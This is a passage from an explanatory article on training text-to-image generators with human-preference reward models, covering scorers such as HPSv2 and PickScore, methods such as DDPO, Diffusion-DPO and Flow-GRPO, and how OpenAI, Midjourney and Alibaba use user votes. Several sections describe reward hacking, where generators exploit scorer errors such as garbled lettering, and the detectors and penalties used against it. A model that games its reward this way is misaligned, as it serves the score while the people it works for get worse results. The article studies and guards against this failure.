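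So people agree enough for a model to learn which images most of them would reject. There is much weaker evidence that they share what most people call taste, a preference among competently made images.

### Do the features carry what people agree about?

VisionReward gives the best evidence that most of what the HPD v2 annotators agreed on reduces to checks a person could write down. Its 61 questions and fixed weights predict 81.7% of their choices, within two points of HPSv2. The comparison of backbones for HPSv3 supports the same conclusion, since a network with richer features learned more from the same votes.

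A scorer may still predict the preferred image from the wrong feature. The aesthetic predictor is not given the prompt, yet it picks the preferred image in 76.8% of HPD v2 comparisons, 12 points more than plain CLIP, which measures fit to the prompt. On Pick-a-Pic it does no better than chance. HPD v2 annotators were told to put looks before relevance, while Pick-a-Pic users wanted to see their own ideas drawn. The features that predict preference therefore depend on who was choosing and why.

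*DyCoRM* (2026) tested this by having scorers compare images on a stated criterion. Specialised reward models that did well on overall preference were much less accurate on this task, which suggests that they had learned which images people usually prefer but not why. HPSv3++ raises a similar doubt. All the human labels in its last training stage were about aesthetics, but its accuracy on prompt-following pairs rose from 79.8% to 88.1%. Annotators' judgments of aesthetics and prompt-following may overlap heavily, or the scorer may have found a general sign of quality that predicts both.

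A person's choice depends partly on things that are in neither the image nor the prompt, such as the picture a Pick-a-Pic user had in mind. More data from the same app would not help a model predict that part of the choice, although a record of the user's earlier choices might.

### Does the scorer hold for new generators and prompts?

Wu, Hao and colleagues included five generators in their test set that were absent from the training set, and HPSv2's accuracy was still 83.3%. But HPSv2 itself scores all five (GLIDE, LAFITE, VQ-Diffusion, VQGAN+CLIP and FuseDream) lower than Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, which were in the training set. The test showed that HPSv2 could recognise unfamiliar images that were worse than those in its training set, but new generators usually produce better ones.

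The scorers predict people's choices less accurately when the images are better. PickScore's accuracy fell by 14 points, HPSv2's by 18 and MPS's by 19 between HPD v2 and HPDv3, which includes newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev. HPSv3 did well on HPDv3, but it had trained on that dataset, and its accuracy fell by 17 points on MM-RewardBench2. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each lost less than two points between HPDv3 and MM-RewardBench2. Broad knowledge of images seems to transfer better than training on many votes about older images. The two tests also use different prompts and annotators, so the change of generators may not explain all of HPSv3's loss.

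Scorers are better at ranking generators than at ranking individual images. Ma, Shui and colleagues compared automatic rankings of generators with human ones and found a correlation of 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.30 for CLIP. Averaging over thousands of images cancels many of a scorer's individual mistakes, as long as they don't all favour the same generator. A leaderboard can use these averages, but reinforcement learning needs accurate scores for individual images, because each update compares images that the same generator made from the same prompt.

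The data behind HPSv3++ show how hard this comparison is. Annotators made about 164,000 aesthetic comparisons between images from Qwen-Image, a generator that was not in HPSv3's training data. The team then deleted every pair on which both HPSv3 and a second AI judge disagreed with the annotator, which left about 117,000. HPSv3 gets about 75% of the remaining test pairs right. It got every deleted pair wrong, so if the filter removed the same share of test pairs, HPSv3 agreed with the annotators on only about 53% of the original pairs. Some of the deleted labels were surely careless, but 53% is still close to the 51% to 58% that the older scorers achieved on Stable Diffusion XL pairs. The filter also makes HPSv3++'s score of 79.1% higher than it would be on unfiltered votes.

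The best scorer for one generator may be mediocre for another. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) used several scorers to pick the best of many images from four generators, then used an automatic test to check whether the picked images showed what the prompt described. The paper's own scorer did well throughout, but the ranking of the others changed from one generator to the next.

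There is less evidence on how well these models handle new prompts. Kirstain and colleagues kept all test prompts out of the training set, so PickScore did generalise to unseen prompts, though these came from users of the same app. Wu, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts leave out logos and graphic design, which people judge by different criteria, so HPSv2's 83.3% does not show that it can judge those images.

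As a general claim, then, this one fails. A scorer works near its training data and needs new votes as generators improve.

### Why an accurate score may be unsafe to maximise

Suppose a scorer's only mistake is to give an enormous score to any image with a meaningless scrap of lettering, which appears in one image in 10,000. A test with 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 images, and about four times in five none of them would have the flaw, so the scorer would get a perfect result. In the training runs of Ban and colleagues, the generator produces 1,152 images a round for 150 rounds, or 172,800 in all. At the original rate, about 17 of them would have the flaw. Each would outscore the other images in its group, so the update would make such lettering more common in later rounds.

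Accuracy is an average over images already collected. Maximising the score means searching more widely, including among pictures unlike any that people have judged, and this search finds the scorer's largest overestimates. The Bradley-Terry loss does little to prevent this, because it constrains the score gaps between images in the data but not the scores of images elsewhere. Even within the data, when everyone prefers the same image in a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so there is no correct finite gap to learn.

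When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. This happened with PickScore and also with their own reward model, even though it was trained on 5 million votes.

A more accurate scorer also does not reliably produce a better generator. In the RewardDance experiments, the 4-billion-parameter scorer was less accurate than the 2-billion-parameter one on held-out pairs from the team's own data (65.4% against 69.4%). Yet training the generator Seedream 3.0 with the larger scorer raised its human-rated fit to the prompt from 74.1 to 79.5, compared with 75.3 under the smaller one. Accuracy on pairs from other collections predicted the outcome better, and Wu, Gao and colleagues recommend it as the main measure.

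Even a scorer with no errors could lead a generator to ignore minority preferences. If 60% of people prefer the photograph of the bicycle and 40% prefer the woodcut, the best possible predictor picks the photograph and is right 60% of the time. A generator trained only to maximise this score would produce the photograph for everyone.

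## How an image generator is trained to score higher

Training a generator on a reward score alone makes the reward model's mistakes common and minority preferences rare. Most methods therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained generator ‖ base model)

where the average covers many prompts and the images that the generator makes for them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, take images from the trained generator, work out the logarithm of how much likelier each has become than it was under the base model, and average the results. The number β sets the cost of each unit of divergence.

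Suppose the base model answers the bicycle prompt with a photograph 90% of the time and a woodcut 10% of the time, and the reward model scores photographs 1 and woodcuts 2. Moving to an even split raises the average reward from 1.1 to 1.5. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.51, and the penalty is β times that. If β is 1, the penalty is larger than the 0.4 gain in reward. If β is 0.1, the penalty is only 0.05, so the move improves the overall score. The best generator under this objective multiplies each image's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the total to 1, so when β is small, one style can make up nearly all the images.

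### Denoising as a series of decisions

A reward model scores finished pictures, but a generator produces them over many steps, so training requires a way to determine what to change at each step. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) independently treated every denoising step as a decision. Each decision is based on the prompt, the timestep and the unfinished image, and its result is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when the finished image gets its score.

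Working with single steps makes the mathematics tractable. Reinforcement learning requires the probability of what the generator did, and nobody can compute that for a whole image, because many paths lead from noise to the same picture. In the samplers both teams used, the network predicts a centre at each step and the program adds random noise of a known size, so the formula for a bell curve gives the probability of that step.

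The method of Black and colleagues, called DDPO, adjusts the weights along

gradient = average of [ r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

where c is the prompt, x₀ the finished image, r its score, and ∇ the direction in which to change the weights. For a bell curve, making a step likelier means moving the predicted centre towards the canvas that the step actually produced. Suppose random noise happened to lighten the sky behind the bicycle at one step, and the finished picture scored well. The update then shifts the network's prediction towards a lighter sky at that point. One picture is weak evidence, since the sky may have had nothing to do with the score, but over thousands of pictures the irrelevant accidents tend to cancel.

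This calculation uses only the reward model's output, so any numerical score can serve as the reward. In one test, Black and colleagues rewarded Stable Diffusion 1.4 for pictures that compress to small files. In another, they used the LAION aesthetics predictor, with 45 common animals as prompts. DDPO raised both scores further than reward-weighted regression, which trains the generator to imitate its own images and gives the high-scoring ones more weight. The DDPO variant that reuses each batch of images for several updates did slightly better than the one that discards the batch after a single update.

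Black and colleagues also used a vision-language model to describe each picture, and rewarded the generator when the description matched the prompt. The base model had never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have failed. Trained alongside easier prompts, the generator learned to draw it. It also improved on prompts outside the training set, such as a duck taking an exam. These experiments establish that the optimiser works, but not that people liked the pictures more. The researchers left over-optimisation to later work.

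DDPO has no KL penalty. Fan and colleagues added one in DPOK, which uses ImageReward as the reward. The divergence between finished images is as hard to compute as their probabilities, but they proved that it can't exceed the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. DPOK penalises that sum instead. They also compared DPOK with supervised tuning on a fixed set of the base model's images, weighted by score, and found that DPOK was generally better for both prompt fit and image quality. Supervised tuning can only imitate pictures that the base model already makes, while DPOK scores new pictures as the generator changes. This also lets the generator move toward kinds of pictures that were rare in the reward model's training data.

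### Following the reward model's gradient

DDPO and DPOK are policy-gradient methods, which use only the reward model's score for each image. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, all from 2023, also use the reward model's gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would change the score. They pass this gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps to adjust the generator's weights, and they usually need far fewer images than policy-gradient methods.

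Tracing a score back through dozens of denoising steps uses a great deal of memory and, as Fan and colleagues warned, can become numerically unstable. ReFL, which Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, avoids tracing through most of the steps. It denoises normally up to a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished picture from there, and traces the score through that prediction alone. DRaFT and AlignProp save memory by training a small set of added weights and by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. Both can also trace the score through only the last few steps.

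Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*. ReFL and DRaFT reached high LAION aesthetic scores that DDPO couldn't match, but their images' prompt-fit scores fell sharply. Optimizing a score this directly also leads the generator to exploit the scorer's errors.

Kang and colleagues' own method, SQDF, combines the reward model's gradient with a KL penalty. At each step, a fast auxiliary model predicts the finished picture, the reward model scores the prediction, and the gradient adjusts that one step. Training became unstable when they replaced the fast model with four ordinary denoising steps, so even a short chain of steps can cause instability. In a test with a limited number of reward queries, SQDF reached an aesthetic score of 7.87, against 7.80 for an earlier backpropagation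 method that also had a KL penalty. The two methods differed more on ImageReward, which was not used in that training. SQDF scored 1.14 and the earlier method scored −1.69. Kang and colleagues used only automatic scorers, so the result shows that SQDF exploited one scorer less, as judged by another.

ReNO, the noise-optimisation method from 2024, follows the same gradient one stage further back, to the starting noise. It searches for the noise ε that maximises

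r(G(ε, c), c) − penalty for unusual noise

where G is the unchanged generator. The penalty is needed because the generator learned to work from ordinary random noise and may fail on anything else. ReNO suits generators that finish a picture in a single step, since the trace is then short. Its benefit ends with the picture. The next prompt starts from the same generator as before, so a bad reward model can spoil one image but can't change what every other user gets.

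### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the solution of the KL-penalised objective. If the best generator multiplies each image's probability by e^(reward/β), then its probabilities reveal the reward:

reward = β × log(trained probability / base probability) + a constant for the prompt

A generator can therefore serve as its own reward model, with a high score for any image it has made likelier than the base model did. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula removes the constant, because both images in a pair share a prompt:

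loss = −log σ( β × [log p(winner)/p_base(winner) − log p(loser)/p_base(loser)] )

The probability of a whole image is still impractical to compute, so Diffusion-DPO uses the denoising network's errors instead. The training program adds noise to both stored images. The generator and a frozen copy of the base model each try to predict that noise. The loss falls when the generator improves on the frozen copy by more for the preferred image than for the rejected one.

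The loss depends only on how the error on the winner changes relative to the error on the loser, so training can lower it while making the generator worse at both images. Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 0.10 on both. Training can lower the loss by reducing the generator's error on the winner to 0.09, but also by letting its error rise to 0.11 on the winner and 0.15 on the loser.

The method takes little compute because training doesn't generate images or run a reward model. But the stored pairs usually come from older generators, so they provide little information about a newer one's faults. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of DPO for flow models and an online variant, and reports that its own method beat both by a large margin.

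### Group-relative training for flow models

That method, Flow-GRPO, adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had used to train language models. DanceGRPO, also published in May 2025, takes much the same approach. Earlier policy-gradient methods often trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead generates several images for one prompt and uses their average score as the estimate.

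Flow models first need a source of randomness. Their standard sampler is deterministic, so once the starting noise is fixed there are no alternative steps to try and no step probabilities to adjust. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both add fresh noise at every step and compensate for it. *Neighbor GRPO* gives the new step in a readable form:

next canvas = deterministic step − (σ²/2t) × estimated noise + σ × fresh noise

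Here σ sets the amount of randomness. The estimated noise is xₜ + (1 − t)v, where v is the network's predicted direction. If the prediction is exact, v = ε − x₀, and substituting this and xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε gives ε, the noise in the canvas.

The compensation keeps the total noise at the right level. Halfway through, when t is 0.5, the canvas contains noise of size 0.5. If σ is 0.2, the formula reduces this old noise to 0.46 and adds fresh noise of size 0.2. Independent noises combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the total is √(0.46² + 0.2²), or about 0.50. For small steps, the canvases at each noise level therefore have the same distribution as before, but the path to any one picture is now random. Liu and colleagues also found that training images need only 10 steps instead of the usual 40, because the rough pictures are good enough to rank. The trained generator still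 uses 40 steps for its final images.

Suppose the generator makes four bicycle pictures and PickScore rates them. The advantage of each picture is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For this group, the mean is 22.0 and the standard deviation is 0.51.

| Picture | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.8 | +0.8 | +1.57 |
| B | 22.0 | 0 | 0 |
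| C | 21.8 | −0.2 | −0.39 |
| D | 21.4 | −0.6 | −1.18 |

For every step of every picture, the training program compares the step's probability under the new weights with its probability under the old ones. Call this ratio ρ. It starts at 1, and the update maximises the average of

min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) × advantage ) − β × KL

If δ is 0.2 (a value chosen for illustration), raising the probability of A's steps by a fifth lifts their contribution from 1.57 to 1.88. Raising it further adds nothing, because the clip holds ρ at 1.2. The steps that led to D become less likely, down to a ratio of 0.8. B scored exactly the average, so its score makes its steps neither more nor less likely. The KL term for each step is proportional to the squared difference between the directions that the trained generator and the base model predict. The generator then makes four new pictures and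 the cycle repeats.

All ten of A's steps get the same +1.57, including any that made the picture worse. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) assigns credit to individual steps instead.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate tiny differences between scores. If the four scores were 22.008, 22.000, 21.998 and 21.994, the advantages would be exactly the same as in the table, even though the gaps would be a hundred times smaller and might be meaningless. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO* and argue that it causes reward hacking. Instead of using the scores, they have a second model compare every pair of pictures in the group. Each picture's reward is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins.

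Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on scores and on win rates, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check how well the images followed 600 prompts. The base model scored 61.3. Training on HPSv2 scores lowered this to 58.8, training on UnifiedReward scores raised it to 63.6, and training on win rates raised it to 69.5. Win rates still amplify small differences between images, because four images that a judge ranks consistently always get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however alike they are. The gain must therefore come from more reliable comparisons, and part of it may come from the judge, since a reasoning model produced the win rates but not the scores.

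Later variants change other parts of the method. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the sampler deterministic, without the added noise. *Dynamic-TreeRPO* (2025) reports good results without a KL penalty, though *AdaGRPO* (2026) still builds on the clipped, KL-penalised objective. DDPO and DPOK now matter mainly as the source of the idea that denoising is a series of decisions.

### What human raters preferred

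A reward model's score isn't a fair measure of a generator trained on it, because training raises the score whether or not the pictures improve. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 using Flow-GRPO with PickScore as the reward, and the average PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82. Twelve expert evaluators compared the results with the base model's images and rated the trained generator lower on image quality, which covered artefacts, distortions and structural coherence. The full evaluation had 12,000 judgments, from ten comparisons on 100 prompts each.

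Liu and colleagues had reported that image quality did not fall in their own PickScore training, even without a KL penalty, though the images became far less varied. They measured quality with four automatic scorers and used a newer base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but human ratings are better evidence of whether images look worse.

The two teams also disagree about the KL penalty. When Mao and colleagues added one, PickScore reached only 21.84, barely above the base model, and they concluded that the penalty either holds training back or fails to prevent hacking. The run with the higher score therefore seems to have had no penalty. Liu and colleagues say that training with a well-chosen penalty can reach the same reward as training without one, but takes longer. Human ratings of images from such a longer run would settle the disagreement.

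Mao and colleagues keep retraining the reward model. Their method, Adv-GRPO, trains it to distinguish reference pictures made by a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, from pictures made by the generator in training. With PickScore as the starting reward model, Stable Diffusion 3 trained with Adv-GRPO won 70% of comparisons on image quality against the version trained with Flow-GRPO, although their PickScores were almost identical (22.78 and 22.82). Another version used a reward model based on DINO, a vision network trained on images without human ratings. The resulting generator won 72.4% of comparisons with the base model on aesthetics, while its PickScore rose only to 21.90.

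So PickScore missed most of what the evaluators liked. Adv-GRPO is imperfect evidence for learning from human feedback, though, because its reward came largely from Qwen-Image's pictures, which the Flow-GRPO run never used. Copying those pictures doesn't explain the whole gain, since the DINO version also beat supervised tuning in over 70% of comparisons on aesthetics and quality.

Flow-GRPO produces its largest gains on tasks that a program can check. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether an image has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. It also raised the model's accuracy at rendering requested text from 59% to 92%. Both tests used the same kind of check as the training reward, but a correct object count is closer to the actual goal than a high PickScore is.

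### Combining Arena votes with checklists

The best human evidence on current generators comes from the blind votes in the Arena study by Ban and colleagues. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 to 1190 in the first stage of training, which was most of its total gain of 69 points. The full gain means it would win about 60% of direct comparisons with its base model. Ideogram-4 gained 20 points, which means it would win only about 53%. The combined margin of error on its two scores is about 14 points, so its improvement is probably real but small.

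The Arena votes carry little information about missing objects, so the reward adds a faithfulness checklist to the preference score. Gemini 3 Pro turned 10,000 prompts into 182,230 yes/no questions, about 18 for each prompt. For a colouring-book mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, one question is whether there are skulls, and a follow-up is whether they are tiny. If there are no skulls, the follow-up counts as a no. A vision-language model answers the questions during training, and the checklist score is the share of yes answers.

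Rewarding a generator for including requested content can encourage it to add unwanted objects. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam above a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A constraint checklist of 26,213 questions penalises such additions, but only for prompts that the classifier labelled strict. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the classifier on whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time.

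The last part guards against reward hacking. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their first trained generator and found two recurring faults: garbled text that nobody had requested, and a drift towards photographs when the prompt named another style. They wrote a detector for each. The text detector uses only the generated picture, while the style detector compares it with the base model's version, since it is hard to tell from one image whether a drawing has become too photographic.

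The training program puts the preference, faithfulness and constraint scores on a common scale and adds them with equal weights. If a detector finds a fault, such as garbled text, the program sets a positive preference score to zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. For example, a picture with scores of +1.5 for preference, +0.4 for faithfulness and −0.2 for constraints has a total of 1.7, which falls to 0.2 if the picture contains garbled text. The generator gets no reward just for satisfying the detector.

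The update comes from DiffusionNFT, a 2025 method that doesn't need a random sampler. It takes a finished picture, adds noise to it as in ordinary training, and minimises

w × ‖v − target‖² + (1 − w) × ‖(2v_old − v) − target‖²

where v is the new prediction, v_old the prediction before the update, and w a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how the picture scored within its group. If w is 1, this is ordinary training on the picture. If w is 0, it pushes the prediction equally far in the opposite direction. At 0.5, the value for an average picture, the minimum is at v = v_old and nothing changes.

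Ban and colleagues trained one generator without the detectors (stage 1) and another with them (stage 2), then averaged the weight changes from the two (stage 3). AI judges compared each version of FLUX.2-dev with its base model on 1,000 Arena prompts. These are the win rates with the Arena reward model:

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
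| Preference alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, with constraints on all prompts | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| The same, with constraints on strict prompts only (stage 1) | 64.2% | 56.2% |
| Stage 1 reward with detector vetoes (stage 2) | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Stage 2 with detectors as extra reward, not vetoes | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| Stage 2 with vetoes on all prompts | 55.9% | 50.0% |
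| Average of stages 1 and 2 (stage 3) | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Training for preference alone did not beat the base model, and training for faithfulness alone did much worse. Training for both beat the base model with either judge. The evidence for using vetoes instead of added rewards is also strong, with vetoes ahead by about ten points with either judge.

The smaller differences are less certain. Each figure has a margin of about 2.5 points and comes from a single training run. Gemini also picked the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts, which inflates the results in the first column. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, stage 1 won 56.3% and preference with faithfulness won 55.6%, so the benefit of the constraint checklist almost disappeared. Stage 3 held up better, at 60.1%. Ban and colleagues suggest that these prompts were simpler and left less room for improvement.

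More votes improved the reward model, but with diminishing returns. Stage 1 won 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. The judges disagree about whether the Arena votes helped. When PickScore replaced the Arena model, stage 3's win rate fell slightly to 62.6% according to Gemini, but rose five points to 62.3% according to GPT-5.4. The leaderboard results don't settle this, because the paper gives no separate human scores for the two reward models.

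Ideogram-4 was harder to improve. When trained on preference alone, it had a win rate of only 26.6% against the base model. Adding faithfulness raised that to only 40.1%, and the constraint checklist raised it to 55.3%. Gemini was the judge in all these comparisons. Training also damaged the generator's lettering, one of its strengths, so every Ideogram run included an extra reward for rendering the requested words correctly.

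The training prompts were also selected, with a filter removing very short prompts, prompts in other languages and prompts that depended on obscure names. Training on 100,000 unfiltered prompts instead gave a win rate 3.6 points lower. The detectors are also limited to the two faults that the team had already found by looking through failures, so further training could produce a third fault that they would miss.

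## How DALL·E, Midjourney and design tools use feedback

Companies that sell image generators usually disclose much less about their training than Ban and colleagues did. OpenAI's papers on DALL·E mostly cover parts of the system other than human feedback. Midjourney asks its users for votes but doesn't explain how it trains on them. Alibaba has published more about Qwen-Image-2.0 and Wan-Image, including what their reward models are for, but it gives few measurements of how much the feedback helped.

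### OpenAI

OpenAI used human judgment mainly to test DALL·E 2, which it released in 2022. In the paper on the system, Aditya Ramesh and colleagues had people compare its images with those of an earlier generator for realism, fit to the caption and variety. The researchers also scored images with an aesthetic predictor trained on the AVA photo ratings. The paper does not describe training on any of these judgments, but it says OpenAI trained the product version on a larger dataset, filtered for aesthetic quality and safety. Some standard of beauty therefore affected what DALL·E 2 learned, though OpenAI did not describe the filter.

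The DALL·E 3 paper, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), is about prompt relevance. Captions from the web often name only a picture's subject. James Betker and colleagues trained a model to write long captions covering colours, positions and backgrounds, and used them for 95% of the image generator's training examples. A language model then expanded users' short prompts to resemble these captions. People compared the generator's images with those of its rivals for prompt fit, coherence and style, and judged style without seeing the prompt.

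Better captions can explain why DALL·E 3 follows prompts well, but not why its pictures look the way they do. Betker and colleagues' paper leaves out the generator's other training details, so it doesn't rule out preference training. In the DALL·E 3 system card, a safety report, OpenAI warned that tuning a generator for aesthetics can build in beauty standards for people, but it didn't say whether it had tuned DALL·E 3 this way.

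The evidence for the GPT-Image models is more direct. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with image generation built into GPT-4o, which it later offered to developers as GPT-Image-1. OpenAI credited "aggressive post-training" in its announcement but did not describe it. Gabriel Goh, the project's lead researcher, told *The Wall Street Journal* that human trainers had marked typos and malformed hands and faces in generated images. OpenAI said there were slightly more than 100 trainers, and the newspaper identified the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Goh's examples are all errors, so they show that people's corrections improved technical fidelity, but not whether OpenAI also trained the model on which of two flawless pictures people liked more. His account may not apply to the later models, GPT Image 1.5 and GPT-Image-2.

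OpenAI has been retiring DALL·E. In November 2025, it told developers that it would remove DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API on 12 May 2026 and pointed them to the GPT-Image models instead.

### Midjourney's votes

Midjourney was training on its users' preferences by August 2022. In an interview that month with The Verge, *‘An engine for the imagination’*, founder David Holz described an update that had made the images look much better. He said the team had used data on what users liked making, rather than adding paintings to the training data as people might assume. Holz did not explain whether the team had trained on popular images directly or had first built a reward model.

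The company has since collected votes in what it calls rating parties. Before version 6, Holz asked paying members to rate pairs of images, in a message that Geeky Gadgets reprinted. The instructions in Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party!* are typical. Users see two images made from random community prompts and use their own taste to click on the one they find "more beautiful". They can skip a pair if unsure.

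This question isolates aesthetic preference better than the questions used for the research datasets, which also required annotators to weigh errors and prompt fit. But it does little to improve prompt relevance. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney gets personalized models, v7 before summer, video by end of year*, Midjourney followed prompts less well than DALL·E and Ideogram, and the company planned a separate exercise to improve this. Users would write captions for images, then choose the better of two captions.

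Many of the images in Midjourney's first rating round for version 8 were deliberately plain, boring or bad. Midjourney told users that labelling "junk" was a very important part of the process. This makes sense if the votes train a reward model, because the model has to score the generator's failures as well as its successes.

In the third round, announced in Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party*, the aim moved from learning what is bad to learning what is good. The final round, described in another *V8 Rating Party* notice, showed pairs with strongly different looks to calibrate personalisation, which fits the images to one user's taste. A choice between two competent pictures in different styles reveals more about a person's taste than a choice between a good picture and a broken one. For versions 8.1 and 8.2, Midjourney's *High-res rating* asked users to compare unprocessed images at full 2K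 resolution, which no earlier round had done. Votes on smaller copies can't reflect detail that is visible only at full size.

The voters are volunteers, so the most enthusiastic users may have the most influence. Midjourney has tried to correct for this. Its *V7 Rating Party* asked voters to fill in a demographic survey so that the company could balance its default look across the kinds of people in its community. *Aesthetic Research Surveys* offered two hours of computing time for answers about age, gender, country and other traits, which Midjourney planned to compare with users' personalised models. If 80% of the votes came from men and 20% from women, for example, counting each woman's vote four times would give the two groups equal influence. Midjourney has not published its weights or the survey results, and weighting votes can't represent people who don't use Midjourney.

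Midjourney has collected more votes over time, but users have not clearly preferred every new version. When version 7 was about to become the default, the company acknowledged in *Rank images from all time!* that many people, including its own staff, were still "enchanted" by earlier models. Some missed the colours of version 3 or the textures of version 5. Midjourney had users rank images from every version, hoping to bring back some of the older look. Some of this attachment may be nostalgia, but it casts some doubt on the idea that each round of voting brings the generator closer to a fixed standard of beauty.

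### What fills the gaps in a prompt

In *Personalization (--p)*, its launch notes for personalisation, Midjourney explained how votes affect images that nobody has voted on. Prompts leave a lot "unspoken", and the generator fills the gaps with what Midjourney described as the combined biases and preferences of its community. The Decoder reported that Holz gave this as the reason for the recognisable "Midjourney look". Explicit instructions take priority, so a request for a woodcut should still produce a woodcut.

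Midjourney's default look in 2022 came from a mixture of its staff's taste, its users' votes and accidents of the training data. Holz told The Verge that year that the team developed the style by trying many things and rendering a thousand images after each change. It wanted pictures that were generally beautiful and did not look like photographs, because a user who asks for a dog could find a photo of one with a search engine. He also listed features that nobody had planned, such as the frequent use of blue and orange and a woman's face that kept appearing. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that when a prompt contains terms the generator can't interpret, the default can determine almost the entire image.

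Midjourney users can adjust how strongly the generator applies its training to favour artistic colour, composition and forms, according to an older version of the company's *Stylize* page. The stylize setting runs from 0 to 1,000, with a default of 100. According to the current *Stylize* documentation, images made with high values may look more artistic but stray from the details of the prompt. The "raw" option, described in Midjourney's *Style*, applies "less automatic beautification" and can match a requested style more accurately. One of the examples is a child's crayon drawing of a cat, which beautification could easily spoil.

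These pages confirm that Midjourney trains its models to make beautiful images and that this training can make the images follow the prompt less closely. They don't identify the training method. A slider that strengthens or weakens an aesthetic effect could use a form of guidance, a blend of two sets of weights or something else.

Votes also depend on the company's instructions, as with niji・journey, an anime generator that Midjourney develops with the company Spellbrush. Artists and scientists tuned the early version by hand. In *The Study of Aesthetics* (2023), the developers then invited the public to vote for a month. They asked users to vote down photorealistic and non-anime images "even if it's pretty", to vote up subjects that niji rarely drew, and otherwise to follow their hearts. The result would reflect the users' taste within limits that the developers had chosen. Asking for votes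 for rare subjects is an unusual precaution, since popular subjects would otherwise collect most of the votes.

### Guesses about Midjourney's methods

In April 2023 the AI researcher Jim Fan guessed that Midjourney was running RLHF on a massive scale, in a post quoted by Willison (2023). Fan reasoned that users who enlarge one image from a set prefer it to the others, so every enlargement is a free vote. His guess is plausible and fits Holz's remark about user data, but it did not come from Midjourney. For personalisation, Midjourney listed votes on pairs of images and likes on its explore page as sources, but not enlargements. A user may also enlarge an image only to inspect a flaw.

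The blogger thesephist suggested that Midjourney implements personalisation by training either a small set of added weights or a "steering vector", which shifts the generator's internal numbers towards a style. Both techniques exist, and either could produce the behaviour users see.

### Qwen-Image-2.0 and Wan-Image

Alibaba's two reports describe how the company divides "human preference" into several rewards. It trained each of Qwen-Image-2.0's reward models on a separate set of human annotations. The aesthetic reward covers balanced composition, realistic lighting, texture and artistic coherence. The relevance reward penalises images that omit, misread or contradict something in the prompt. The portrait reward covers anatomy, facial proportions and the texture of skin and hair. For image editing, two more rewards check whether the generator made the requested change and left everything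 else unchanged.

*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* includes "realistic lighting" in its definition of the aesthetic reward. That is a sensible standard for a photograph of a bicycle, but a woodcut has no realistic lighting to judge, and the report doesn't explain how annotators handled such cases.

The Qwen Team puts the rewards on comparable scales and changes their weights during training, so that the generator doesn't improve on one at the expense of the rest. If aesthetic scores climb while relevance stalls, for example, the team can give relevance more weight. During training, the generator makes images with classifier-free guidance because this gives the reward models better images to score. The update then uses only the prediction made with the prompt, which saves computing time.

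The report also describes how user feedback guides later training. The system gathers complaints and failures from online use and internal tests, then sorts them by probable cause, so negative feedback can lead to changes unrelated to taste. If the cause is too little reinforcement learning, the system adjusts the reward. If the generator lacks knowledge of a subject, the system finds more training images for people to review. If the generator could have drawn the picture but misunderstood the request, the system changes the prompt rewriter.

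*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* gives little evidence for the gains from its reinforcement learning stage, only pairs of example images from before and after, chosen by the team. It also reports an Arena score of 1168 on 22 April 2026, ninth in the world, but that score reflects the whole model, including its data and architecture. The 78-point gain over the base model that Xu, Gao and colleagues reported is much better evidence, because it compares the generator before and after this training.

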